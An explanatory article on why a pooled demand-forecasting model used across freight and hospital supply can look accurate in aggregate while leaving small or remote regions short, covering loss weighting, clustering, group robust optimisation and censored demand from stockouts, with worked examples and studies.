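# How a single AI model shared by logistics and hospital supply can fail small regions while its average looks good

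## What a shared supply model forecasts and allocates

A supply model is software that estimates how much of each product each place will need and then divides stock and transport among those places. Retailers and freight companies use such models to decide which warehouse should hold what. Some health services, including Sierra Leone's national medicine system, have begun to use them too. An operator who judges the model on totals, such as the quantity of goods it moves across the whole network, may be satisfied with it even when a small region goes short. A region is small in this sense if it contributes little to the total or to the data behind the model, whatever its land area. The model's error may go unnoticed as long as a buffer (spare stock, transport or staff time) covers it. A storm, an epidemic or a factory closure can use up the buffer and turn the error into a shortage.

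A pooled model, which forecasters call a global model, is a single model trained on the records of all regions together. A shared model is one that several organisations or sectors use, either directly or as copies. A national vaccine forecasting model trained on every pharmacy's records is pooled. It would also be shared if a freight company used it to plan its own deliveries.

### One planning cycle

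NHS England's *Forecasting Vaccination Demand* is a good public account of such a cycle. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, runs an automated system that orders COVID-19 vaccines and delivers them to about 6,000 sites. Its data scientists built a new forecasting model for pharmacies, the largest group of sites.

The cycle starts with past records for each site and day: the number of vaccinations, the bookings for the next 14 days where the site provides them, the number of slots the site can offer, the weekday, the bank holidays and the days left in the campaign. The older method, used before anyone trained a model, applied fixed rules and relied heavily on bookings and slots, so sites that did not report them consistently already got unreliable forecasts.

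A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a type of neural network, uses these records to forecast vaccinations at each pharmacy for today and the following 14 days. It is a pooled model, which means it uses the same parameters for every pharmacy. The team trained it on the two campaigns of 2024, validated it on the spring 2025 campaign and tested it on the autumn and winter campaign of 2025. In that test, it was more accurate than the team's earlier machine-learning model on all four measures. NHS England planned to put it into live use in spring 2026.

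Allocation comes next. Amazon uses its software to settle what to buy, where to place it, how to store it and finally how to ship it, as its forecasting director Abhishek Gupta told Supply Chain Dive. The working part of this step is an optimiser, a program that looks for the cheapest plan that meets a set of conditions. Abdelhak and Wu (2026), in *Simplifying Fulfillment Approximation with a Machine Learning Surrogate Model*, give the simplest version for a single product:

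minimise Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

subject to 0 ≤ xᵢⱼ ≤ uᵢⱼ on every route, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ dⱼ at every place with demand.

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of units to send from i to j, cᵢⱼ is the cost of sending one unit, uᵢⱼ is the capacity of the route and dⱼ is the demand at j. In a live system dⱼ has to be a forecast, because nobody knows next week's demand. If the forecast for a place is too low, the plan can satisfy every condition and still leave that place short. The last condition can be met only if there is enough stock to cover total demand. When there isn't, the operator needs another rule to decide which places go short.

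For a master's project at MIT, Abdelhak and Wu trained a neural network to imitate a slower simulator of order fulfilment. Over 150 test runs, its weighted error on total shipping cost was 1.39%. Its F1 score for predicting which routes carried any goods was 0.860 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms). The two figures are on different scales and come from a simulation, but they illustrate that a model can get a total nearly right without getting every route right.

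After each delivery, the operator records what the sites received or used. NHS England compares forecasts with outcomes on a dashboard, which staff can break down by site, local health board and region. *GXO sets out AI transformation agenda* (Duddy, 2026) draws on an interview with Nizar Trigui, technology chief of GXO, a company that runs warehouses for other firms. It reports that about 70% of GXO's sites are on a system that collects data every night, which the company uses to retrain its models regularly. If a worker rejects a recommendation, GXO records the reason and uses it to refine the logic. But a site can't record the use of goods that never reached it, so a shortage in one round of deliveries may look like low demand in the next.

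### Where freight and hospitals differ

Both sectors follow the same steps, but the cost of being a unit short differs between them. The newsvendor rule, a standard result in inventory theory, shows how this cost affects how much to stock. Let Cᵤ be the cost of being one unit short and Cₒ the cost of having one unit too many. Expected cost is lowest when the planner stocks enough to meet all demand with probability Cᵤ / (Cᵤ + Cₒ). A retailer that loses £3 on a missed sale and £2 on an unsold item should aim for a probability of 3/5, or 0.6. A hospital that considers a missing item nineteen times as costly as a spare one should aim for 0.95.

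NHS England's vaccine model produces forecasts at three such levels, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Under the newsvendor rule, 0.6 is the right level if missing a dose is one and a half times as bad as wasting one. That seems defensible for a vaccine that most people can come back for, particularly as NHS England wants to limit waste and can move to a higher level where necessary. The ordering system may also add its own reserve. But 0.6 would be a strange setting for a surgical implant. The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from NHS Supply Chain, the national body that buys and delivers hospital products, lists fewer cancelled procedures among the benefits of more reliable supply. Yari Holzer, who directs medical technology procurement at University Hospital Tübingen, argues that the lowest price can no longer be the main objective. *5 AI Lessons for Building Resilient Healthcare Supply Chains* (Robinson, 2026) reports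 his view from a webinar that Amazon Business co-hosted.

The harm a shortage does also depends on whether a substitute is available, which a count of missed units doesn't measure. A shopper may accept another brand, and a shipper can often put a late pallet on tomorrow's lorry. A hospital can usually replace one make of examination glove with another. But a patient can only receive compatible blood, and a surgeon who has planned an operation around one implant can't always switch to the next size.

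The timing of demand also differs. Amazon offers outside businesses parcel delivery in two to five days, seven days a week. COVID-19 vaccination in England runs in two campaigns a year of about three months each, with little or nothing in between. Demand for blood varies with the seasons and with emergencies, according to techUK's *NHS Blood and Transplant* (2026). Hospital orders also arrive by several routes. A 2023 tender notice from NHS Supply Chain describes catalogue orders, electronic feeds, automatic replenishment from forecasts, and orders triggered when an item is used in an operating theatre. For winter, NHS Supply Chain has a peak plan of 6,000 items and a watchlist of around 200 high-risk products, according to its *Business Plan 2026-2027*.

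An operator who used one model for both freight and hospital goods would therefore need to give it separate costs and calendars for each. Otherwise, the model would plan hospital supplies using freight's costs and calendar, and one bad forecast could affect both sectors at once, which is known as correlated failure.

### The basic measures, in a two-region example

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A depot has 2,000 units of one product in stock. A city region needs 1,900 units a week and a remote region needs 100, so the stock exactly covers one week's demand.

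In this example, one pooled model forecasts demand for a city and a remote region, and the depot ships exactly what the model forecasts. The city forecasts are off by 8%. They are a total of 76 units too high at some sites and 76 too low at others, which makes 152 units of error. The city sites are close together and lend each other stock, so nobody in the city goes without. The model forecasts 60 units for the remote region, which has no neighbour to borrow from.

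| | City region | Remote region | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units needed | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Forecast | 1,900 | 60 | 1,960 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 152 | 40 | 192 |
| Weighted error | 8% | 40% | 9.6% |
| Units delivered | 1,900 | 60 | 1,960 |
| Unmet demand | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Fill rate | 100% | 60% | 98% |

Throughput is the quantity of goods a network moves or delivers in a given time, here 1,960 units a week. Fill rate is the share of requested units the network delivers, and unmet demand is the number of requested units it doesn't deliver. Weighted error is the sum of the absolute forecast errors divided by total demand. Planning software often lists it as WAPE. AWS's *Demand Intelligence*, for example, includes it along with other accuracy measures that a customer can track at a chosen level of detail.

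The overall error is low because the city accounts for 95% of demand and the remote region for only 5%. The combined error is 0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 40%, or 9.6%. The remote region's error is five times the city's but raises the overall figure by less than two percentage points. A manager who looks only at the last column sees a fill rate of 98% and has little reason to look further. Meanwhile, the depot still holds 40 units, the same number that the remote region lacks.

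### Who uses such models

Large retail and freight networks have gone furthest in using shared supply models. Retail Technology's *Amazon announces AI innovations* (2025) reports that Amazon announced a new AI forecasting model for its own supply chain in June 2025. Amazon says the model forecasts demand for hundreds of millions of products a day and is already used by its networks in the United States, Canada, Mexico and Brazil. Gupta told Inside Retail that it processes over 400 million items, and the company can use the forecasts to place stock for a single city or neighbourhood. According to Amazon's own figures, the model contributed to a 10% improvement in long-term national forecasts for sales events and a 20% improvement in regional forecasts for millions of popular items. The regional figure covers only popular items and doesn't show whether forecasts improved for the smallest regions.

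Amazon also sells this kind of forecasting to other firms. Its cloud computing arm, AWS, released a planning tool called Amazon Connect Decisions in April 2026 (AWS, 2026). According to Amazon, the tool combines one of the company's own supply-chain models with Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series model, and selects and tunes a mix for each product. A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of other series, so a customer with little history of its own can still get a forecast. Early users include Wells Vehicle Electronics and TVS Motors, so different companies are drawing on the same underlying models. When a planner corrects a forecast, the software also applies the correction to similar products, so a mistaken correction may spread as well as a good one. AWS lists retail, consumer goods, automotive and industrial manufacturing among the industries that can use the tool. The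 list is open-ended but does not mention health care.

GXO has a comparable arrangement for warehouses. It says it keeps data from more than 1,000 sites across many industries in a single data store, and that its models predict replenishment and guide the distribution of stock. Trigui told Duddy that the company can install a globally developed model at a site and then train it to fit that site's characteristics. GXO has committed to at least 50 sites in 2026. In its direct warehouse operations, people still approve the system's recommendations.

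Health supply is mostly at an earlier stage than the vaccine forecast. NHS Supply Chain handles more than 8 million orders a year for over 16,000 locations, according to Health Business' *Transforming NHS procurement*. Yet in its business plan it still wants to replace "labour intensive manual spreadsheet processes" with planning tools, and it intends only to explore uses of AI. NHS Blood and Transplant, which supplies blood to hospitals in England, intends to buy a system for forecasting, inventory and distribution. Hospital staff still spend long hours counting boxes by hand, according to Pennic (2026) in *Healthcare Supply Chain Leaders Must Transition to Self-Managing AI Inventory Rooms*, which reports advice from the research firm Gartner. Cardiff University researchers are studying pretrained models for public health supply, as Hewage (2026) describes in *Forecasting & decision support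 for public health supply chains*, but this work has not yet reached deployment.

Two companies come close to using one model for both logistics and hospital supply. Amazon opened its freight and warehouse network to outside businesses, names health care among the industries it serves, and offers them the benefit of its AI forecasting models. The first customers it announced were Procter & Gamble, 3M, Lands' End and American Eagle Outfitters, none of which is a hospital. GXO comes closer because it operates in both sectors and has a model that it adapts from site to site. NHS Supply Chain (2025) awarded it a seven-year contract to store and deliver hospital products from October 2025, with eight distribution centres and more than 300 delivery vehicles. Intertek's *ISO9001 Certificate* (2026) confirms that GXO was providing warehousing, transport and inventory services for the NHS in April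 2026. But neither GXO's description of its platform nor NHS Supply Chain's plan shows that the model is used at the NHS warehouses.

There is no documented case of Amazon or GXO using one model to plan both freight and hospital supply. Parcel carriers such as DHL and UPS, American hospital purchasing groups and other software suppliers may be further along. For now, the concern about a model shared by both sectors is an inference from what happens in each sector separately.

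## How training on the average neglects small regions

A forecasting model learns by adjusting its parameters to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. The loss usually adds up or averages the errors on all the training records. Suppose it is the weighted error from the two-region example. For the whole network, that is

E = Σ sᵣeᵣ

where sᵣ is region r's share of total demand and eᵣ is the weighted error within that region. In the example, the city's 8% and the remote region's 40% combined to only 9.6%, because the city has 95% of demand.

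If a change to the parameters lowers the city's error to 7% and raises the remote region's to 55%, the total becomes 0.95 × 7% + 0.05 × 55%, or 9.4%. This is lower than before, so training keeps the change. The city has 19 fewer units of error a week and the remote region has 15 more. At these shares, a one-point drop in the city's error outweighs any rise of less than 19 points in the remote region's.

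A region's small share of the average hurts its forecasts only when the model has to trade accuracy in one region for accuracy in another. This happens when one set of parameters has to fit places that behave differently, or when the model is too small or trains too briefly to fit them all. If the model could fit each region separately, improving the city's forecast would not worsen the remote region's, and minimizing the total error would also minimize the error in each region. A lack of local records is a separate problem, because it limits any model of the region, even one trained without the city's data.

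Many losses average over records instead of units, so a region's weight is its share of the records. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) makes this point about medical data, where a group's weight depends on how often doctors happened to order a particular combination of tests. It adds that a low average loss doesn't guarantee good results for every group, especially one with few records. Similarly, a clinic that reports only every other week counts for half as much as it should, and demand that goes unrecorded during a stockout makes it look even smaller.

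### One set of parameters for regions that differ

Another invented example isolates the effect of shared parameters. A model forecasts how many dressings a clinic will use from the number of patients it expects. City clinics use one dressing per patient, while remote clinics use three because their patients live far away and take spares home. City clinics account for 95% of the records and remote clinics for 5%, and patient numbers have the same spread in both.

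The model multiplies the number of patients by a single slope, b, and training minimises the squared error. Because the spread of patient numbers is equal, it affects both regions alike and drops out of the calculation, which leaves

minimise 0.95(b − 1)² + 0.05(b − 3)².

The minimum is at b = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.10. A remote clinic that expects 100 patients needs 300 dressings, but the model forecasts 110, which is 63% too low. The forecast for city clinics is 10% too high.

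For every 100 patients, the model forecasts 110 dressings, which exactly matches total demand because the 95 city patients need 95 and the five remote patients need 15. Collecting more records in the same proportions wouldn't help. Even with a million records, the slope would still be 1.10.

A better model could have a separate slope for each region, or take the region as an input and learn the difference. According to *When Does Pooling Pay?* (2025), Montero-Manso and Hyndman showed that a pooled model can always match a set of local models in principle. Whether it does in practice depends on its flexibility, its inputs and the records it has from each place. Forecasters usually check by fitting both kinds of model and comparing them.

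### Underfitting and overfitting

A model trained on the average often underfits a small region, which means it fails to learn the region's pattern even from its training records. The dressings model's predictions, for example, are 63% too low on the remote records it trained on. The term "overfitting to the average" is therefore often misleading, because an overfitted model matches accidental details of its training records and then does worse on new ones.

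Overfitting happens when a flexible model has very few records from a region. It can memorise ten weeks of orders, including a one-off delivery for a vaccination day, and then forecast the eleventh week badly. An analyst can distinguish overfitting from underfitting by comparing the region's error on the training records with its error on held-back records. If both are high, the model is underfitting. If only the error on the held-back records is high, the model is probably overfitting, although a real change in demand would produce the same result.

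When records are scarce, a pooled model may be the safer choice even if it is biased. Suppose a single weekly record from the remote clinics gives an estimate of their slope that is typically off by 6, because patient numbers are small and irregular. The average of n such estimates is typically off by 6/√n, which is 3.0 for four records, about 1.9 for ten and about 0.95 for forty. The pooled slope of 1.10 is always off by 1.9. The planner is therefore better off with the pooled slope when there are four weeks of data, but a local slope is clearly better with forty. At around ten weeks the two are about equally accurate, and a mixture of them would probably beat either.

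### How the loss changes which region loses out

The loss function also affects which region a model serves badly. Suppose the planner forecasts one weekly total for each region and must choose between the two models from the start of this section.

| Loss | Errors of 8% and 40% | Errors of 7% and 55% | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 24,704 | 20,714 | Second model |
| Sum of absolute errors | 192 | 188 | Second model |
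| Average of each region's percentage error | 24% | 31% | First model |

Squared error favours large regions most because it squares the error in units. In the first model, the city accounts for 94% of the squared loss and 79% of the absolute loss. If the planner divides each region's error by its own demand before averaging, the city accounts for 17% and the choice reverses.

Scaling each series this way gives every series equal weight, but not every region. If the city has 38 sites and the remote region has two, the city still has 95% of the weight. Scaling also gives a site that orders two boxes a month as much influence as a large hospital, so random variation at tiny sites can shift the shared parameters.

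Absolute error has a different weakness. In the dressings example, it would give a slope of exactly 1, because the best answer under absolute error is a median and 95% of the records have a slope of 1. The remote records would not affect the result at all. Under squared error, they at least raise the slope to 1.10.

The same thing can happen within a single series. *Beyond Model Ranking* (Nie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a product with no demand on 90% of days and demand for 100 units on the other 10%. The forecast that minimises squared error is 10 units a day, while the one that minimises absolute error is zero. A forecast at any quantile up to 0.9 would also be zero, including the 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 quantiles that NHS England uses for vaccines. Vaccination at a busy pharmacy is much steadier, but an item that a remote clinic orders a few times a year could follow this pattern. Because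 weighted error is built from absolute errors, a planner who uses it to judge models will tend to favour forecasts that are too low for these items.

### Pooled training in a retail study

Nie and his co-authors work at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, and the main part of their study measures how pooled training affects different types of demand. They used 31,213 daily retail sales series, each 89 days long. They trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and a Temporal Fusion Transformer, the same type of network as NHS England's vaccine model. For each type of demand, they calculated the bias, which is the total forecast minus total demand, divided by total demand. The types overlap, so a series can have many zero days and also be highly variable.

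| Model and training loss | All series | Steady demand | Many zero days | Highly variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, squared | +3.5% | +2.2% | +11.6% | +26.2% |
| XGBoost, absolute | −8.8% | −3.0% | −38.5% | −68.5% |
| Transformer, squared | −0.4% | +1.5% | −8.2% | −33.0% |
| Transformer, absolute | −7.6% | +1.6% | −53.0% | −89.4% |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who looks only at totals, because the model is almost unbiased overall but its forecasts for highly variable products are a third too low. Absolute error makes the shortfall much worse, as the example of the product with many zero days would suggest.

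Nie and colleagues then trained a separate XGBoost model for each type of demand. They scored how unevenly bias was spread across types, where zero means that every type has the same bias as the whole. With squared error, the score fell from 0.243 for the pooled model to 0.041 for the separate models. Weighted error fell only from 46.8% to 46.2%, so someone watching that figure alone would have missed most of the improvement. Random groups of the same sizes scored 0.26, slightly worse than pooling, so the gain came from grouping similar series rather than from having more models.

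The result was similar on M5, a public dataset of Walmart sales, where the score fell from 0.422 to 0.036 and random groups again made no real difference.

Separate training didn't help with every loss. With absolute error, the unevenness score rose from 0.675 to 0.899, because a model trained only on erratic products learns their median, which is often close to zero. Pooling had partly hidden this problem by mixing in steadier products. For neural networks, the gains were smaller and less consistent. On M5, separate training cut the weighted error of the NHiTS network from 75.3% to 67.6%, but lowered its unevenness score only from 0.473 to 0.400.

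A larger pooled model didn't solve the problem either. The team tried XGBoost models with 50 to 1,600 trees at several depths. The best pooled score was 0.116, while separate models with only 50 trees scored between 0.022 and 0.046. The pooled settings with the lowest squared error didn't have the most even bias, so tuning on total error can select a less even model. This test covered only decision trees, and a very large neural network might behave differently.

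Pretrained models can have this problem too. The researchers applied Chronos-Bolt, an earlier relative of the Chronos-2 model in AWS's planning tool, to M5 without further training. Its forecasts were about 1% too high on average, but 11% too high for steady products and 33% too low for highly variable ones.

These groups are types of demand, not regions. The study is relevant to small regions if their orders are sparse and erratic. That seems likely for a remote clinic, but the study didn't test it. Its main dataset has a stable weekly pattern with no long-term changes, so the biases arose without a storm or an epidemic disturbing demand.

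### Regional gaps in satellite images and poverty maps

Researchers in image recognition were measuring gaps between regions several years earlier. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets for testing how well models handle distribution shift, a difference between the data they are trained on and the data they are used on. In one dataset, a model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. It is trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. There are far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas, so the benchmark scores a model by its accuracy in its worst region.

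In another WILDS task, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images of countries that weren't in its training data. The benchmark calculates the correlation between estimates and survey results separately for urban and rural areas, and uses the lower one as the model's score. A single overall correlation could be misleadingly high, because if cities are richer than villages, a model can do quite well just by telling the two apart, even if it can't tell a poor village from a less poor one.

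In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models generally performed worst on satellite images from Africa. Africa had the second-smallest number of training images, but Oceania had even fewer. So a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Differences between regions, or between earlier and later images of the same region, probably matter too.

*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) uses a training set with 1,582 African images, which is 2% of the total, and a test set that is 12% African. Africa therefore counts six times as much in the test as in training. A freight network that expands into remote areas could face a similar change, which would raise its average error even if its error in each region stayed the same.

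*OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same satellite images by country or territory instead of by continent, because conditions vary so much within a continent. But smaller groups can contain very few examples, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) warns that accuracy in the worst location is "extremely brittle" when a location has only a handful, since one mistake can decide the score. Training a model on its worst region runs into the same problem.

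### When pooling helps

A pooled model, trained on data from many sites, is easier to maintain than hundreds of separate models, can forecast for a new site with no history, and can learn a weekly or seasonal pattern from many noisy series at once. On road traffic data, *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that a pooled model was more accurate than individual models at every forecast horizon.

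Electricity is a closer parallel to regional supply, because a grid operator also has to forecast demand in many places of very different sizes. In *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting*, Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung (2025) used hourly data to forecast demand one hour ahead in 42 areas of Alberta, Canada. They compared one model per area, one pooled model for all areas, and one model for each cluster of similar areas. They trained the models on data from 2011 to 2022 and tested them on data from 2023.

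In the table below, the average error is a percentage of each area's peak demand, and every area counts equally. The worst-area error is a percentage of actual demand and comes from the area where that percentage was highest.

| Model and measure | One per area | Pooled | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, average error | 2.14% | 2.19% | 2.15% |
| Ridge regression, worst-area error | 47% | 36% | 36% |
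| XGBoost, average error | 2.35% | 2.28% | 2.26% |
| XGBoost, worst-area error | 150% | 254% | 180% |
| LightGBM, average error | 2.35% | 2.28% | 2.27% |
| LightGBM, worst-area error | 148% | 196% | 166% |

Pooling slightly reduced the average error for the two tree-based models, XGBoost and LightGBM, but slightly increased it for ridge regression, a linear method that has to use the same coefficients everywhere, as in the dressings example. Ridge regression still had the lowest average error of the three in every column.

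The worst-area figures are more striking but harder to interpret. For XGBoost, pooling raised the highest percentage error from 150% to 254%. When error was measured against peak demand, however, the highest error fell slightly, from 6.67% to 6.38%. The two measures probably differ because percentage error becomes very large when actual demand is close to zero. The percentage error might matter more to a planner worried about a clinic running out of its last few boxes than to one deciding what size of lorry to use.

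Pooling reduced the tree-based models' error by almost 5% in areas where demand was stable, but by only 0.4% for XGBoost and 2.1% for LightGBM in areas where demand patterns had shifted. Ahmadi and colleagues also report that the pooled models forecast monthly and annual peaks better than local ones, which is useful because shortages are most likely at peaks. However, all 42 areas had about twelve years of hourly records, so the study offers little evidence about regions with hardly any data.

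Forecasts of total demand can improve while local forecasts get slightly worse. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) forecasts electricity demand one day ahead at more than 100 points in one American utility's network. It compares a single pooled model with three models, each for a cluster of similar points. Clustering reduced the average error in the utility's total from 12.75 to 11.92, about 7%. At individual points, the average error rose from 0.38 to 0.39, and a measure that penalises large errors more heavily rose from 0.67 to 0.74.

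Triebe and colleagues suggest that smaller groups made each model more likely to overfit, while differences between the models made their errors more likely to cancel out in the total. A connected electricity grid can make some use of that cancellation, but hospital supply often can't, because 40 spare boxes in the city don't help a remote clinic until someone moves them.

The same study also tested forecasting only a national total and dividing it by historical shares. At individual points, this method was more than twice as inaccurate as repeating the demand from 48 hours earlier. The pooled model, which forecast each point directly, was about 14% more accurate than the 48-hour rule. So a pooled model may neglect some places and still be far better than no local forecast.

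### Reweighting the training data

The simplest remedy is to multiply the small region's errors by a number greater than one during training. For the two models compared at the start of this section, a weight of 1.3 on the remote region is enough to reverse the choice. This reweighting needs no new data and little extra computing, and it works well when the region's low weight in the average is the only problem.

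Giving small regions extra weight works less well if the regions behave differently and the model can't represent the difference. If the planner weights both regions equally in the dressings example, the slope becomes 2. Remote clinics are then 33% short instead of 63%, but the city forecast is 100% too high. The extra weight mostly moves the error to the city, and the sum of absolute errors rises from 19 to 100 dressings per 100 patients. Separate slopes of 1 for the city and 3 for the remote clinics would eliminate the error.

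Reweighting can also make overfitting worse. If a region has ten records and each counts 19 times, training strongly favors fitting every random quirk in those records, because the extra weight increases their influence without adding information about the region.

### Clustering similar regions

Clustering handles differences between regions by giving each group of similar places its own model. The largest measured gain among these studies was at JD.com, where clustering cut the unevenness of XGBoost's bias by 83% under squared error. In Alberta, clustering partly reversed the rise in XGBoost's worst-area percentage error, bringing it down to 180%, still above the 150% from separate local models. When the Alberta team grouped similar hours of data instead of whole areas, LightGBM's average error fell to 2.22% and its worst-area error to 160%.

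The main drawback is that each model has less data, which is why Triebe's team limited themselves to three clusters. Their model is a compromise, because it fits the trend and seasonal pattern separately for each place and shares only the more complex parts. In a supply network, a similar model could fit a remote clinic's seasonal pattern separately and still use data from other clinics to learn, say, the effect of cold weather.

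Other researchers use the data to choose how much to pool. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) treats the choice as an optimisation problem, with a penalty for each additional group and a further penalty for groups whose members have very unequal amounts of data. A series can also have its own model. As a safeguard, the traffic study returns a cluster's members to the pooled model if the cluster's own model does no better on held-back data. With this safeguard, clustering improved on the pooled model at every horizon. A very small region, though, may have too little held-back data to show which model is better.

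How the planner forms the clusters also matters. A remote mining town may have more in common with an industrial suburb than with the farming district next to it. The random groups in the JD.com study had the right sizes but brought no benefit, so a planner who groups regions by administrative boundary could easily do the work of clustering and gain nothing from it.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

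Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the worst group's error. If Lᵣ(f) is the loss of model f in region r, ordinary training minimises Σ pᵣLᵣ(f), where pᵣ is the region's share of the training data. Group DRO instead solves

minimise over f: maximum over r of Lᵣ(f).

Equivalently, the model has to do well under the least favourable set of regional weights. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as a search over these weights that emphasises the groups with higher loss. In practice, an algorithm raises the weight of regions where the current model does badly, updates the model under the new weights, and repeats both steps until the weights settle. Of the two models in the opening example, group DRO would choose the one with errors of 8% and 40%, because its worst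 error of 40% is lower than the other model's 55%.

Group DRO considers only the region with the highest error. It would let the city's error rise to 39% in order to lower the remote region's error from 40% to 39%, which would raise the overall error from 9.6% to 39%. If demand in one region is so irregular that no model could forecast it well, that region will always have the highest error, and training may focus entirely on it while neglecting regions where forecasts could improve. In the dressings example, group DRO and equal weighting both give a slope of 2, so neither method can make up for the model's lack of a separate slope.

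*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which large neural networks reached zero training error but still failed on the worst group in testing. Group DRO had nothing left to correct, because no group had a higher training error than the others. Strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training records, gave good worst-group results in those experiments by keeping the network from memorising the small group.

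Group DRO also needs more data as the number of groups grows. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to m log(m)/ε², where m is the number of groups and ε is how far the result may be from the best possible one. Going from 10 regions to 100 would therefore take about 20 times as many samples, and halving ε would take four times as many. The paper's algorithm lets the number of samples vary from one round to the next, which is useful when some regions report less often than others. But it doesn't remove the basic data requirement, and a region with ten records can't supply thousands of new ones.

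DeconDTN-Toolkit describes a less extreme version, by Eastwood and colleagues, that minimises the error a model stays below with a chosen probability, for example in 90% of regions. WILDS similarly scores a model of product reviews at the tenth percentile of users instead of by the worst user. These versions are less sensitive to one hopeless or badly recorded region, but that region could be the one that most needs help.

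For regional demand forecasts, measured gains from group DRO are harder to find than gains from clustering. A supply planner therefore has better reason to try clustering first, with a fallback to the pooled model, and then use moderate weights for regions where forecasts are still poor. If a region has almost no records, neither approach can recover a pattern missing from the data, so the planner needs information from outside the order history, such as the size of the local population.

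## How stockouts and missing records hide regional demand

A clinic can only record the use of goods it has. If D is demand in a given week and S is the stock available, recorded use is

U = min(D, S).

The record matches demand until stock runs out. It then stops at S, the available stock, and any further demand goes unrecorded, which is called censored demand.

In the two-region example, the remote region needs 100 units, receives 60 and records 60. The forecast is also 60, so a planner who compares it with recorded use finds no error. Across both regions, the recorded error is 152 / 1,960, or about 7.8%, instead of the true 9.6%. The recorded fill rate is 100%.

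The same record would make a better model look worse. Suppose a second model forecasts the city equally well and correctly forecasts 100 units for the remote region. That forecast looks 40 units too high against the recorded 60, and the model's overall measured error is 9.8%. The planner would therefore keep the first model, which leaves the region short.

### How past use sets future supply

Many health services order supplies based on past use. The review *Pharmacy inventory management practices and constraints in Asia-Pacific hospitals* found that past use was the most common basis for order quantities, with examples from 12 countries. In Ethiopia, a federal official interviewed for *Obstetric Emergency Supply Chain Dynamics and Information Flow* said national planners usually rely on the quantities issued from stores because they don't have figures for actual consumption.

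The table below shows the remote region's stock at the start of each week for five weeks under three rules. The region needs 100 units every week.

| Week | Stock set to last week's use | 25% added, ample supply | 25% added, supply rationed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 94 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 117 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 125 | 60 |

Without a margin, the region's stock never rises above 60 units, and it can fall if the region's needs vary. After one week in which the region uses only 50 units, its stock drops to 50 and can't rise again, because recorded use never exceeds stock.

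A 25% margin corrects the problem as long as the depot has enough stock. The region uses the extra units, the higher use raises the next order, and by the fourth week the region has more than it needs. A 5% margin would also work but would take 11 weeks.

The margin stops working when the depot runs short and divides its stock in proportion to orders. Suppose it has 1,960 units a week. The city orders 2,375 units, its use of 1,900 plus 25%, and the remote region orders 75, its use of 60 plus 25%. The depot can fill only 80% of these orders, so it sends 1,900 units to the city and 60 to the remote region, as before. A supplier that rations by past purchases in a crisis would also preserve the old shares.

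A separate log of requests would show the missing 40 units, provided staff ask for what they need. But Hasselback, Crawford and colleagues (2014) warn in *Rapid diagnostic test supply chain and consumption study in Cabo Delgado, Mozambique* that requests can also distort the picture of consumption and lead to cycles of shortage and excess.

Some patients stop coming when a health post runs out of medicine, and neither a stock card nor a request log would count them. Adhikari, Ranabhat and colleagues (2024) interviewed 59 health workers and managers in Nepal's Bagmati province for *Procurement process and shortages of essential medicines in public health facilities*. A health assistant in Chitwan said that patients sometimes needed more medicine than the year before, but the health post couldn't supply it, and its authorised stock level then fell. Another, in Makwanpur, said that a post that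 used to see 50 to 60 patients now saw 10 to 20 because people had stopped coming when medicines ran out.

These are individual accounts, and Adhikari and colleagues consider slow procurement the main cause of the shortages. Still, staff at remote posts reported shortages, while most staff at posts near cities did not.

### Malaria supplies in Zambia and Mozambique

Two studies of malaria supplies help show how much censored demand matters. *The Impact of Inventory Management on Stock-Outs of Essential Drugs* (Leung, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs daily stocks of a malaria medicine from 975 photographs of stock cards at 145 Zambian clinics. During a government trial in 2009 and 2010, one group of clinics had a target of four months' stock, based on the average amount they had issued per month over the previous three months, while another group had a two-month target. In early 2010,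 up to 30% of the surveyed clinics ran out of at least one version of the medicine, although the national warehouse had plenty.

Timing was the main problem. Malaria cases start to rise in December, but the December order reflected low use in the autumn. In the team's simulation, rain delayed the larger January and February orders until April. By May, when the season was ending, the clinic had about five months' supply.

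The simulated fill rate under the four-month rule was 88%. Using true demand instead of recorded issues raised it by less than two percentage points, while raising the target from four months to five brought it to 95%. Censored demand was therefore a small part of the problem in Zambia, probably because a four-month target already gave clinics room to recover. A six-month target raised the fill rate to 97% but also raised peak stock from 4.3 to 7.8 months of demand, which could be too much for a small storeroom. The simulation also assumed unlimited stock at the warehouse, so we can learn little from it about what happens when supplies are scarce.

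In Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province, supply from the higher levels was less dependable. Each month, health centres there received enough malaria tests to bring their stock up to twice the previous month's use. That margin is generous in principle, but deliveries took longer than the planned two weeks and often had to wait until the district received stock.

Hasselback and colleagues estimated demand at 13 centres from periods when tests were available. On average, unrecorded demand was 78% of recorded use, so the records captured about 56% of demand. (The 78% must be a share of recorded use, although the study describes it as a share of total need, because the highest value for a single centre is 149% and a share of total need can't exceed 100%.) The study period covered the rainy season, so the average for a whole year may be lower.

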